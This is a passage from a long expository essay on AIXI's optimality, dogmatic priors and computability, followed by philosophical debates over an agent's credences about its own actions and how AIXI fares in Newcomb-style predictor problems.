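AIXI is a policy that maximizes this sum. Because Hutter defined it that way, proving that it is optimal in this sense only requires checking that a best policy exists, which it does when the agent has finitely many actions and percepts and its rewards are bounded. This kind of optimality is called Bayes-optimality, and it means that no policy does better by the agent's own weights. It is closely related to Hoang's standard. If ξ supplies Emma's expectations for each action, every action AIXI takes is counterfactually optimal.

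*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says AIXI is optimal in the precise sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior (the weights w). The report comes mostly from Google DeepMind, and Hutter is one of its authors. It adds that AIXI "does not achieve the highest reward in every individual environment". A more specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of tasks, even with the same training data, although AIXI would eventually win if the set became broad enough. In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed V(π, ξ) as a measure of an agent's intelligence. AIXI has the highest possible score on that measure, and *From AGI to ASI* treats AIXI as the endpoint that increasingly capable AI systems could approach.

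No agent can do best in every environment, as Hutter showed with a simple example in 2000. In one environment, choosing L at the first step leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and choosing R leads to "hell", with no reward from then on. Another environment swaps the two. The agent has to make its first choice before it has any evidence about which environment it is in, so either choice leads to hell in one of them.

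Hutter nevertheless hoped for more than Bayes-optimality. His main claim in 2000 was that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program would solve problems or learn significantly faster. He suggested testing this by comparing each action in AIXI's own history with the action that an agent who knew the true environment would take at that point. If the share of wrong decisions went to zero, AIXI would be asymptotically optimal. This test is less strict than comparing total rewards, since an action that leads to permanently low rewards counts as only one wrong decision. He claimed that AIXI would be asymptotically optimal in every environment "of relevance", but he had no proof and noted an obstacle. The mixture's predictions become accurate for the actions AIXI takes, but AIXI also needs accurate predictions for the actions it doesn't take in order to choose correctly.

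### Actions that AIXI never tries

Leike and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau, also an author of the 2026 report, proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but in general it doesn't learn what rewards other actions would have brought.

A small example shows how this can happen to an agent that maximises expected reward. The agent lives forever and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B either always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the agent assigns only 10% weight to the possibility that it always gives 1.

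Pressing A forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.8) = 2.5. If the agent tries B and it gives a reward of 1, the agent can keep pressing it, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. If B gives 0, the agent can go back to A at the next step, which is worth 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. Trying B is therefore worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3, which is less than 2.5, so the agent presses A. It learns nothing about B by pressing A, so it makes the same calculation at every later step. If B in fact gives 1, the agent receives half the reward it could have had, although it never makes a wrong prediction about the button it presses.

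A more patient agent would try B. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing A forever is worth 5 and trying B is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05. In this sense, Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI solves the trade-off between exploring and exploiting implicitly: it explores when it expects the information to be worth more than the reward it gives up. Leike and Hutter say that a discounting Bayesian agent doesn't have enough time to explore sufficiently. Both statements can be true, because the less patient agent is right not to try B if it gives B a 10% chance of being rewarding, but it can lose a lot of reward if that 10% was a poor guess. AIXI explores as much as its prior weights justify, so how well it does depends heavily on those weights.

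### Dogmatic priors

The weights depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. In 2000 Hutter thought this choice affected AIXI only slightly. Solomonoff's theory was a good precedent, since changing the machine there adds at most a constant number of prediction errors. A predictor that starts with bad weights still sees what comes next, whatever it predicted, so the evidence corrects it.

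Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such protection. Take any computable policy π, for example "do nothing", and imagine an environment H that punishes disobedience. As long as the agent follows π, H behaves exactly like the universal mixture ξ. After the first departure from π, H pays nothing forever. Now let ε be a small positive number and define a new mixture:

ξ′ = ½ × H + (ε/2) × ξ

This is also a universal mixture, since it still gives every environment in the class some weight, and some universal machine generates it. An agent that uses ξ′ starts out giving H a weight 1/ε times as large as that of ξ. While it follows π, H and ξ make the same predictions, so no percept it receives can change this ratio. Departing from π is worth nothing if H is true. With values on a scale from 0 to 1, it is therefore worth at most

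ε / (1 + ε)

which is slightly less than ε. The agent keeps following π for as long as it expects π to yield more than ε. With ε = 0.01, it will do nothing indefinitely if doing nothing promises it more than 1% of the maximum. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because the fear of hell holds the agent to an arbitrary doctrine that it never tests.

For example, an agent might earn 1 for every bit it predicts correctly and 0 for every mistake. A policy that gets every third bit right earns 1/3 on average, while guessing at random earns 1/2. A dogmatic prior can still make AIXI follow the worse policy by making it expect low future rewards if it deviates. This works only on an agent that looks ahead. If AIXI considers only the next reward, it succeeds at prediction whichever universal machine its prior is based on.

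For an agent with a lifetime of m steps, Leike and Hutter also build an "indifference prior" under which every policy is equally good. With two possible actions, 0 and 1, the machine that defines the prior uses the first m bits of each program as a key. Wherever the key has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program. All keys are equally likely, so whatever the agent does, every sequence of actions is equally likely to reach the environment. The agent's choices therefore make no difference to its expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

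Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. One proposal is to require that the machine and some standard reference machine can each run the other's programs using a short translator. The dogmatic prior can meet this requirement. With ε = 0.01, the translator in one direction needs only 7 bits, and the translator in the other direction, which has to describe π and ε, is also short if π is something as simple as "do nothing". The proposal also requires choosing a reference machine, which raises the original question again. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the probability distribution he was looking for turned out not to exist.

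Genewein and colleagues give this problem less weight. They say that people often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant but that it may matter in practice, and they suggest that the remedy may be to collect as much data as possible from sources of interest. More data would help with many poor priors but not with a dogmatic one, because no data the agent receives while following π can lower the weight of H relative to ξ.

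### Pareto optimality and asymptotic optimality

An optimality guarantee that didn't depend on the weights would avoid these difficulties. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, including "do nothing".

The argument resembles the example of heaven and hell. Suppose that some rival policy did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must choose differently after some history, so take the first such history. Now consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does what π would do and 0 forever if it doesn't. This environment has a short description and belongs to the class, and π does better in it than the rival, which contradicts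 the assumption. The same argument works for any policy, so every policy is Pareto optimal, and being Pareto optimal is no evidence that a policy is good.

The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence doesn't provide an independent standard either, since it uses the same weights. AIXI gets the highest score if the machine that defines its weights also defines the test. With a dogmatic prior, its score on another machine's test can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. A policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, depending on the test.

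Asymptotic optimality is more demanding. Its strong form requires that, in every environment of the class, the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value available from its current history shrink to zero. Leike and Hutter cite a 2011 proof by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no agent, computable or not, can achieve this. Roughly, the difficulty is that an action that has been worthless so far might become valuable at any time. If the agent stops trying the action, it may miss the change, but it gives up reward each time it tries.

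The weak form requires only that the average gap shrinks to zero. AIXI fails this test too, but Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which adds deliberate exploration to Bayesian planning, passes it with any universal machine. Leike and Hutter aren't sure passing is a good sign. BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when it knows they are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also pass by falling into a trap where no action earns any reward, because the best value available there is zero and the agent achieves it.

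AIXI does better in some narrower classes of environments. In ergodic Markov decision processes, for example, the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always recover from its mistakes. If the agent also looks further ahead as it ages, the Bayes-optimal policy for this class is strongly asymptotically optimal. But for the class of all computable environments, Leike and Hutter conclude that no optimality result for AIXI is both nontrivial and independent of the choice of machine.

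This seriously limits AIXI's use as an objective standard of intelligence. It matters less for the comparison with Hoang's theorem, because an AIXI with a dogmatic prior still chooses well at every step by its own credences.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

No program can calculate AIXI's actions. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this by contradiction. If a program P did calculate them, one could write an environment D that runs P alongside the agent. D gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what P outputs, and a reward of 1 at every step once the agent has done anything else. Since P is a program, D is computable and has some positive weight w in the mixture.

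When AIXI is placed in D, it follows P, by assumption, and receives 0 reward at every step. Its predictions become accurate for the policy it follows, so it comes to expect almost no reward from continuing to follow P. But D has predicted every percept correctly, so D's weight is still at least w, and in D a single departure from P yields the maximum reward from then on. Departing is therefore worth at least w. Once AIXI expects less than w from continuing, it must depart from P, which contradicts the assumption that P calculates its actions.

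An incomputable quantity may still be limit computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answer so that the answers approach the right one, even if nobody can tell how close the latest answer is. Leike and Hutter think that any ideal for AI should at least be limit computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical research. They show that an AIXI that discounts an infinite future is not limit computable, at least under the 2005 book's definition of value and with a suitable universal machine. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* had described AIXI as limit computable. Their results also show that AIXI with a finite lifetime is incomputable, but leave open whether it is limit computable.

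They identify two causes. The first is that two actions may be tied in value. If both seem to be worth about 0.5, better and better estimates may never show whether their values are exactly equal or differ in some distant decimal place. AIXI can take either action in a tie, but it has to establish whether there is one. The second cause is that the 2005 definition considers only futures in which the environment keeps sending percepts forever, and the probability of those futures is hard to determine.

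Two changes fix these problems. The agent can choose an action whose value is within some small ε of the best, so it no longer has to detect exact ties. One can also define value step by step, so that rewards received before the environment stops still count. With these changes, Leike and Hutter obtain an infinite-horizon version of AIXI that is ε-optimal and limit computable.

Limit computability is still far from practicality. Hutter's 2000 paper also describes a computable variant, which runs every program up to a fixed length for a fixed time per step and selects among their outputs. It performs at least as well as any agent within the same limits that can prove its own estimates of future reward, but each extra bit of permitted length doubles the number of programs it has to run. Joel Veness and colleagues built a more practical approximation, which considers a much smaller class of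 environments and has learned to play a simplified version of Pac-Man. Genewein and colleagues write that Universal AI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. They also point out that AIXI can't consider worlds that contain another AIXI, because it is incomputable and so falls outside its own class of environments.

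## The assumption that rewards ignore the agent's credence about its action

Hoang explains in one paragraph, with one equation, why his theorem doesn't apply to AIXI. In AIXI's framework, the expected reward for an action doesn't depend on how likely the agent thought it was to take that action. For a decision X and any two credences p and q,

E[R | X and P[X] = p] = E[R | X and P[X] = q]

Reward independence is the assumption that rewards do not depend on the agent's credence about its own action. Hoang's two-box game violates it as badly as possible, since the expected reward for box 1 is either 1 or 0, depending on Emma's credence.

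Emma knows her own credences. If her credence in X is 0.3, she is certain that it isn't 0.8, so for her one side of the equation is 0 / 0. The equation makes better sense as a comparison between two agents who face the same problem but differ in how strongly they expect to do X. Reward independence requires X to have the same expected reward for both.

The presence of a predictor doesn't necessarily violate this assumption. In the Damascus case, the man's chance of surviving in Aleppo is 5% however strongly he expected to go there. The assumption can also fail without a predictor. In Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic-ray case, the less likely the agent thought it was to take an action, the more strongly taking it suggests that a cosmic ray has damaged the agent, and the lower the action's expected reward.

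AIXI's definition guarantees reward independence because the environment's response can depend on the history and the latest action, but not on the policy that produced the action. Everitt and colleagues call such a model dualistic, because the agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through its actions. If an agent tosses a biased coin that gives it a 60% chance of choosing L, and the coin selects L, the environment receives L but not the probability.

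Hoang's equation is about Emma's credence, whereas the limit on AIXI's environments is about the actual probability that the policy takes an action. The two are equal if Emma knows the policy, but they can differ, for example when Dan is deterministic and she is 50% sure of what he will do. An environment that receives only the action cannot respond to either.

### Why some single action is always best

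Take an agent that acts once, and let its policy π choose action a with probability π(a). Write ν(e | a) for the probability that the environment answers a with the percept e, and r(e) for the reward that e contains. The expected reward of a is

Q(a) = Σ ν(e | a) × r(e)

where the sum runs over the percepts. The value of the policy is the average of these figures, weighted by how often the policy takes each action:

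V(π) = Σ π(a) × Q(a)

Since π doesn't appear in ν, it doesn't appear in Q(a) either, so each Q(a) is a fixed number. The value is therefore a linear function of the policy's probabilities. Moving 0.1 of probability from an action worth 3 to one worth 5 adds 0.2 to the value, whatever probabilities the policy started with.

A policy's value is an average of the values of its actions, so it can't be higher than the value of the best single action. The agent therefore loses nothing by always taking that action. Randomising does equally well only if all the actions it mixes tie for best.

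For an agent that acts many times, the argument works backwards from the last step. Whatever the history before that step, the agent faces a one-step problem in which some single action is best. Once those final choices are fixed, the step before is also a one-step problem, with the later rewards included in its Q. Wyeth and Hutter's value formula treats the policy and the environment as separate factors. It weights each reward by the probability that the policy produces the actions, given the percepts, times the probability that the environment produces the percepts, given the actions. AIXI can therefore consider only single actions at each step without missing a better randomised policy.

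### A game in which Omega reads the policy

Suppose instead that Omega can read the policy. The agent chooses between two boxes and takes box 1 with probability p. Omega knows p but not which box the agent will take. It puts a reward of 1 in box 1 if p is at most 1/2, and in box 2 otherwise. The policy's value is then p when p is at most 1/2, and 1 − p when p is higher.

| Probability of taking box 1 | Reward in box 1 | Reward in box 2 | Value of the policy |
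|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Tossing a fair coin is the best policy, with a value of 1/2. The two policies that don't randomise are the worst available, so we can no longer assume that some single action is best.

At p = 1/2, the reward is in box 1, so taking box 1 outright looks better than tossing the coin. But a policy of always taking box 1 has p = 1, and Omega then leaves box 1 empty. The derivation above fails because Q now depends on π. The agent can't use the boxes' contents under one policy to judge a switch to another, because the contents would have been different under the other policy.

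With n boxes and Hoang's rule for filling them, Omega always chooses a box that the policy takes with probability at most 1/n, so the agent loses with probability at least 1 − 1/n. This is the same bound as in Theorem 1, but here it applies to the agent's actual chance of losing. In Hoang's game it applied only to Emma's forecast, and Dan could win every round.

Rewards can depend on self-prediction without causing a problem. In Hoang's main version of Newcomb's problem, Omega fills the opaque box with a probability equal to its credence in one-boxing. If Omega has no data beyond Emma's, its credence equals hers, and the expected reward for one-boxing rises steadily with it. This violates reward independence, but two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at every credence, so Emma can still expect Dan to choose well. Theorem 1 applies only if the ranking of the actions changes with her self-prediction.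 A fixed ranking is therefore enough for AIXI to avoid the theorem, and reward independence is a stronger assumption because it fixes the rewards too.

### How AIXI escapes

Suppose reward independence holds, and Emma expects a reward of 0.7 from box 1 and 0.4 from box 2. At first she is 50% sure that Dan will take box 1. She then learns that he reads her rankings and nearly always follows them, so she raises her credence to 0.9, and later to 0.99. The expected rewards stay at 0.7 and 0.4, whereas in Hoang's game Omega would have responded by putting the reward in box 2. Her reason for expecting Dan to take box 1 therefore still holds, and she can be 99% sure that he will make a counterfactually optimal choice. She can get as close to certainty as she likes, provided she leaves box 2 the small positive credence that Definition 2 requires.

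The example assumes that Emma learns nothing about the boxes from learning about Dan. This is closer to prior independence, a separate assumption about how an agent's initial beliefs about its policy relate to its initial beliefs about the environment.

Hoang writes of AIXI's credence that it will take a given action, but standard AIXI has no such credence. Applying Hoang's equation to AIXI therefore requires supplying P[X] from outside.

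Wyeth and Hutter describe a way to do this. Start with an environment ν and give every action some positive probability P(a), such as an equal share. The probability of taking a and receiving e is then P(a) × ν(e | a). To find the probability of e given a, Emma divides by P(a):

P(a) × ν(e | a) / P(a) = ν(e | a)

The credence in the action cancels, so adding any self-predictions in this way leaves the expected reward of each action unchanged, and reward independence holds automatically. The theorem would therefore not apply to AIXI even if it had credences about its own actions, as long as those credences had no bearing on which environment it was in.

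Reward independence protects AIXI, and having no self-predictions would not be enough without it. In the policy-reading game, Omega looks at the bias of a coin, so it doesn't matter whether the agent has any credence about how the coin will land. Theorem 1 is about credences, so it doesn't cover an agent that has none, but that agent still can't win more than half the time, and any box it always takes is empty.

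AIXI's class of environments excludes only environments that would respond differently to two policies after the same history and the same action. The class includes an environment that always puts the reward in box 1 and another that always puts it in box 2. Against any one policy, Omega behaves exactly like one of these two.

### Spohn's case against probabilities for acts

Some philosophers think an agent should have no credences about the actions it is choosing between. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, held that an adequate decision model must not contain subjective probabilities for the agent's acts, apart from trivial ones such as the probability of an act given that same act. He preferred a model by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, in which each act has its own probability distribution over consequences and the agent picks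 the act with the highest expected utility. An AIXI environment has the same structure, since it gives a distribution over percepts for each action and, like Fishburn's model, assigns no probabilities to the actions.

This ban isn't the same as reward independence. If every possible bias of the coin counts as a separate act, Fishburn's model can describe the policy-reading game. The act "take box 1 with probability 1/2" is worth 1/2, and the act "take box 1" is worth 0. AIXI's framework can't describe the game this way, because its environments receive only the action the coin selects.

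Spohn's ban extends to every event that depends on the act. Take the student whose credence in passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. If she is 62% sure that she will pass, her credence in studying must be

(0.62 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.6

So if she may not have a credence that she will study, she may not have one that she will pass either. She may have only the conditional credences, 0.9 and 0.2, which are all she needs to compare her options.

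Spohn's main reason for the ban is that probabilities for acts play no role in a decision. The agent chooses the act she likes most, "be its probability as it may", and how much she likes an act depends on what she thinks will result from it.

James Joyce, who defends credences about one's own acts, agrees with part of this. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes his remark that it is always fallacious to reason that you are likely, or unlikely, to do something and so should do it. He is right if reward independence holds. But in Hoang's game with two boxes, Emma could soundly advise Dan, "You are unlikely to take box 1, so you should take it", because Omega puts the reward there when her credence is at most 1/2. Spohn's argument therefore relies on something like reward independence, since an agent can safely ignore how likely her acts are only if the rewards don't depend on it.

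Spohn could reply that a deliberating agent has no such credence for Omega to use. Whether this answers Hoang depends on who must lack the credence. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), suggests a milder version of the ban on such credences, in which the mind has one module for credences and another for choices, and only the first has access to predictions of the choice. These modules are much like Emma and Dan. Theorem 1 requires only that Emma have credences about what Dan will do, so it is compatible with the milder ban.

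But if Emma kept those credences from Dan, she couldn't even tell him which box holds the reward, because that would reveal whether her credence in box 1 is above 1/2.

### The betting argument

Rabinowicz's weak thesis is that a deliberating agent never gives any of her options a credence of exactly 0 or 1. His strong thesis is that she gives them no credences at all. Hoang's assumption of imperfect knowledge, applied to a single mind, would satisfy the weak thesis and violate the strong one, whereas AIXI satisfies both.

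The best-known argument for the strong thesis starts from betting. Suppose a bet costs C and pays a stake S if a certain statement is true. If a person would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet when C is $90 and S is $200, her betting rate for the statement is C / S = 90 / 200 = 0.45. On a common view, her credence in the statement is also 0.45.

Spohn claims that bets on one's own acts don't work like this. Rabinowicz gives the example of an agent for whom act B is worth 4 more than act A. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 would gain her 5, which makes A the better choice, so she should accept the bet and do A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to stake but would gain her only 2, so she should refuse it and do B. Her behaviour therefore doesn't fit any single betting rate. Rabinowicz objects that this assumes she is certain that she will do A once she has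 taken the first bet. For that, she would have to be certain of her own rationality, which conflicts with the weak thesis.

Levi's version of the argument goes further. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, written in reply to Rabinowicz, sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. An agent's credence in a statement equals her betting rate for it, because the purpose of credences is to calculate expected values.
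2. If someone offers her a bet on option a while she is choosing between a and b, she now has four options: a or b, each with or without the bet.
3. If she prefers a to b, she should accept any price up to the full stake, because she can win the bet by doing a. Her betting rate for a is therefore 1.
4. So she is certain that she will do a.
5. Something she is certain she won't do is not an option for her, so b was never an option.
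6. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the only options anyone ever has are the best ones, and the principles of rational choice never rule anything out.
7. Those principles must sometimes rule something out, so a deliberating agent should not have credences about her options.

To illustrate the step about prices, suppose that a is worth 5, b is worth 3 and the bet pays 10 if she does a.

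| | Price 6 | Price 9 | Price 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do a and take the bet | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Do a and refuse the bet | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Do b and take the bet | −3 | −6 | −7 |
| Do b and refuse the bet | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Doing a and taking the bet is the best combination at any price below 10, and at 10 it ties with doing a alone.

Rabinowicz accepts these figures but denies that they reveal her betting rate. She is willing to take the bet together with a, but that doesn't mean she would take it by itself. He compares her to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle who is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but won't be willing to accelerate if he has any doubt that he will change lanes. Similarly, if the agent has any doubt that she will do a, she shouldn't pay 10 for a bet that can pay her at most 10.

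Levi replies that such doubts do not arise in the situation he describes. If doing a and taking the bet is an option, the agent is sure that she will do both if she chooses it. An agent who considers the bet by itself, wondering whether she will do a, is treating her action as outside her control. Levi allows her to have credences about her action in that case, because she isn't deliberating.

This reply seems right about the bet, but it makes the first step harder to believe. A person who controls whether she wins will pay up to the full stake, even if she hasn't made up her mind. Her price shows that she can do a, but little about how likely she thinks she is to do it. Levi himself writes that a betting rate measured during deliberation doesn't reveal a degree of belief.

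Rabinowicz grants for the sake of argument that certainty removes an option, but calls the claim controversial, since an agent can be sure that she won't do b while believing that she could. Levi corrects Rabinowicz's wording of the weak thesis. Something can have probability 0 and still be a serious possibility, such as a fair coin landing heads forever. Levi's version requires only that each option be a serious possibility for the agent.

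### Whether a different bet could measure the credence

Rabinowicz also considers a version of the betting argument that doesn't assume certainty. The offer of a bet on A gives the agent a new reason to do A. This raises her credence that she will do A, so the bet can't measure what her credence was before the offer.

Rabinowicz points out that a bet placed today would also give the agent a reason to act later, so this reasoning would rule out credences about actions in the distant future, which Levi allows. One could exempt these credences by imagining that the agent forgets the bet right after placing it, but an agent who is choosing now has no time to forget. Rabinowicz therefore concedes that if credences simply are betting rates, a deliberating agent has none for her options. He concludes that credences are not betting rates.

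He then describes an arrangement that could measure them in principle. The agent agrees to a price and a stake for a bet on her own action, and the other party decides whether she must buy the bet or sell it. She has no idea which side she will get, so the agreement gives her no extra reason to do the action or avoid it. Suppose she is the student who is 60% sure that she will study, the stake is $100, and she judges agreements by whichever of buying or selling has the lower expected value. She would expect to lose $10 if she had to sell at $50 or buy at $70. She expects to lose nothing either way only at $60, so the price she agrees to reveals her credence of 0.6.

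Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty about the other party is very rare and that the arrangement is impractical for measurement. The arrangement also relies on a cautious rule for decisions under uncertainty that not everyone accepts. But it shows that a credence about one's own choice can have some connection to betting, even if ordinary bets can't measure it.

### Whether self-prediction is of any use

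Levi says that an agent may have such credences, and he doesn't claim that they are incoherent. But he says they are a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, because the agent can't use them to calculate expected values.

Rabinowicz gives three answers. First, an agent needs a reason to drop a credence, even a useless one. If the student was 60% sure yesterday that she would study today, and her evidence is still good, merely beginning to deliberate doesn't undermine it. Second, self-predictions can save effort, since she needn't think much about an unattractive option that she is very unlikely to take. Third, they help to explain unstable decisions, such as the one in Damascus.

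The dispute affects how one can state Newcomb's problem. Suppose that 95% of the people the predictor expects to one-box do so, and likewise for those it expects to two-box. To calculate the expected reward for one-boxing, an agent needs the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing, given that she one-boxes. That probability depends on her credence about the forecast, which, together with the two 95% figures, also fixes her credence that she will one-box. If she thinks each forecast equally likely, she is 50% sure that she will one-box and expects $950,000 if she does. If she gives the forecast of one-boxing only a 10% chance, she is 14% sure and expects about $679,000.

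Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem in this form isn't a proper decision problem. This form also violates reward independence, since the agent's expected reward for one-boxing depends on how strongly she expected to one-box. The difficulty disappears if the 95% is the chance of a correct forecast given each choice. She then has the figures she needs without assigning credences to her own choices, which is why Rabinowicz thinks a version of evidential decision theory could survive even if Levi were right.

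### Gaps in an agent's credences

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek rejects the ban and argues that the gaps it leaves in an agent's credences would cause trouble throughout probability theory. In one of several examples that Liu and Price quote, you are 50% sure that you will choose red wine this evening. Under the ban, that credence vanishes when you start to deliberate, and a new one appears when you have decided. Neither change comes from updating on evidence, as Bayesians say it should. In another example, you work out how likely some unnamed person is to make a certain choice, and then discover that the person is you. It would be odd if you then had to give up your credence while onlookers who know less about you could keep theirs.

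Liu and Price, who defend a version of the ban, think such gaps are common and harmless. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% sure, but she has no new figure yet. Any reasoner that takes time to update will have gaps like this. That is no reason for a gap in AIXI, however, because AIXI's definition sets no limit on how much it can calculate between a percept and the next action.

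Their deeper argument concerns what the question "What will I do?" means to someone who is deciding. They imagine the owner of a bed and breakfast who asks a guest whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. While the guest is making up his mind, he can answer the second question only by answering the first, which he does by considering the reasons for having toast, not evidence about his habits. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) makes a similar distinction using a volunteer whose brain contains a chip that lets neuroscientists control his behaviour. The neuroscientists tell him they will send him for a walk at lunchtime, so he predicts that he will go. If he had decided to go, he would also expect to go, but because of his reasons for walking rather than evidence about what the chip will do.

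This suggests a weaker claim about what a deliberating agent may use as evidence. In *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), Vavova states the ban on self-prediction as the claim that, when deliberating, it isn't rational to consider evidence about what you are likely to do. She argues that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of this view and the best argument for it. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) finds that the arguments against self-prediction don't justify banning it from deliberation altogether. They do suggest that the standards a fully rational and strong-willed person would follow still have some force for people who expect to fall short of them.

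Liu and Price also think that much of the dispute is about words. Suppose the hotel guest's phone could predict his order while he was still deciding. They would not count the phone as part of the agent, because it doesn't share responsibility for the choice. They accept that one could call the guest and the phone together an "extended agent", to which the ban wouldn't apply. Hoang's Alice, who consists of Emma and Dan, is an agent of this kind. Their argument therefore gives no reason to deny Emma the credences that Theorem 1 requires.

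## How AIXI fares against a predictor

AIXI can face many kinds of predictor. Under reward independence, an environment can't respond to the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions, but it can respond to the latest action and the whole history. Whether AIXI can face a particular predictor therefore depends on what information the predictor uses.

The easiest case is a reward that depends on the action the agent has just taken, such as 1 for L and 0 for R. A "predictor" that sees the action before claiming to have predicted it is no harder for AIXI than any other environment.

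### Matching pennies against a forecaster

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose AIXI gets a reward of 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Its opponent is a program that counts AIXI's past choices and plays whichever AIXI has chosen more often, or heads if the counts are equal.

This opponent forecasts AIXI's choices and beats a predictable player. An agent that always chooses heads loses every round, while one that tosses a fair coin wins half the time. But the forecast depends only on the history, so AIXI's class of environments includes this opponent. An agent that knows the counting rule can win every round.

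| Round | Earlier heads | Earlier tails | Opponent plays | Winning choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Heads | Tails |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Tails | Heads |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Heads | Tails |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | Tails | Heads |

This is the repeated version of Hoang's game with different labels. In that game, Emma based her credence only on Dan's past choices, so a program can calculate it without access to anyone's mind. AIXI can therefore play the game, as long as the credence comes from an outside forecaster with a fixed rule and not from AIXI itself.

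The same holds for a more sophisticated forecaster, such as one that looks for patterns in AIXI's choices or in how AIXI breaks those patterns. The universal mixture gives the forecaster some weight as long as it is a program that works from the history. A complicated forecaster has a longer program and a lower starting weight, so AIXI may need more evidence before giving it substantial weight. After that, AIXI can work out the forecast before choosing and do the opposite.

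AIXI can learn to beat the forecaster, but it may not. Losing with heads suggests that tails would have won, but only if exactly one choice wins in each round. AIXI's mixture also contains environments in which both choices lose, and others that punish the agent forever for choosing tails. A dogmatic prior could give these last environments so much weight that AIXI would keep choosing heads and losing.

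### Counterfactual mugging

The counterfactual mugging problem uses information that isn't in the history. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if Omega has forecast that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent knows the rules and believes that Omega forecasts well.

A policy of paying after tails is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100.

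No environment in AIXI's class can represent this problem. Suppose the coin lands heads for two agents, one who would have paid after tails and one who would have refused. They have received the same percepts and taken the same actions, so any environment in the class must give them the same chance of $10,000. But Omega gives the money only to the agent who would have paid.

AIXI's class of environments includes one that always pays after heads and one that never does. In both, refusing after tails saves $100, so an AIXI that considers only these two will refuse. If Omega predicts this, it pays AIXI nothing after heads. The reward in counterfactual mugging depends on what the agent would do after a history that never happens, rather than on the probability of the action it is about to take, as in the policy-reading game of the previous section. Counterfactual mugging is therefore a problem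 even for agents that never randomise.

AIXI can handle the problem with a small change, in which Omega repeats the game and, after heads, pays $10,000 if the agent paid the last time the coin landed tails. The reward now depends on a past action. A fair coin lands heads once, on average, before the next tails, so each $100 payment earns an average of one $10,000 prize. An AIXI that has learned this rule and has enough rounds ahead of it will pay. Before a single toss, it would also sign a contract that let Omega collect the $100 automatically after tails, if Omega offered one, because signing is an action that the environment receives.

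### Newcomb's problem in AIXI's framework

In Newcomb's problem, Omega fills the opaque box before the agent chooses. AIXI's class of environments can model this problem, even though it excludes environments that know the action in advance. The class only requires that no percept depend on a later action, and AIXI doesn't see inside the opaque box until it has chosen. A program can therefore wait for the action, then report a million dollars if AIXI took one box and an empty box if it took both. AIXI's history would be the same as if a real Omega had filled the box the day before.

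If both boxes were transparent, AIXI would see whether the million was there before choosing. AIXI's class of environments doesn't include one in which that percept matches the later choice, because such an environment would violate the rule.

Let R be the $1,000,000 and r the $1,000. Suppose AIXI plays once, and three kinds of environment are consistent with its history. Environments that fill the opaque box according to AIXI's action have total weight w. Those in which the box is full whatever AIXI does have weight v, and those in which it is empty whatever AIXI does have the remaining weight.

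| Environment | Weight | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills the box according to the action | w | R | r |
| Box always full | v | R | R + r |
| Box always empty | 1 − w − v | 0 | r |

Taking one box is worth (w + v) × R. Taking both is worth v × R + r. The v × R appears in both, so one-boxing is better if

w > r / R = 0.001

AIXI should therefore take one box if it assigns a probability above one in a thousand to the environments that respond to its action. This threshold is the same however AIXI divides the remaining probability between full and empty boxes.

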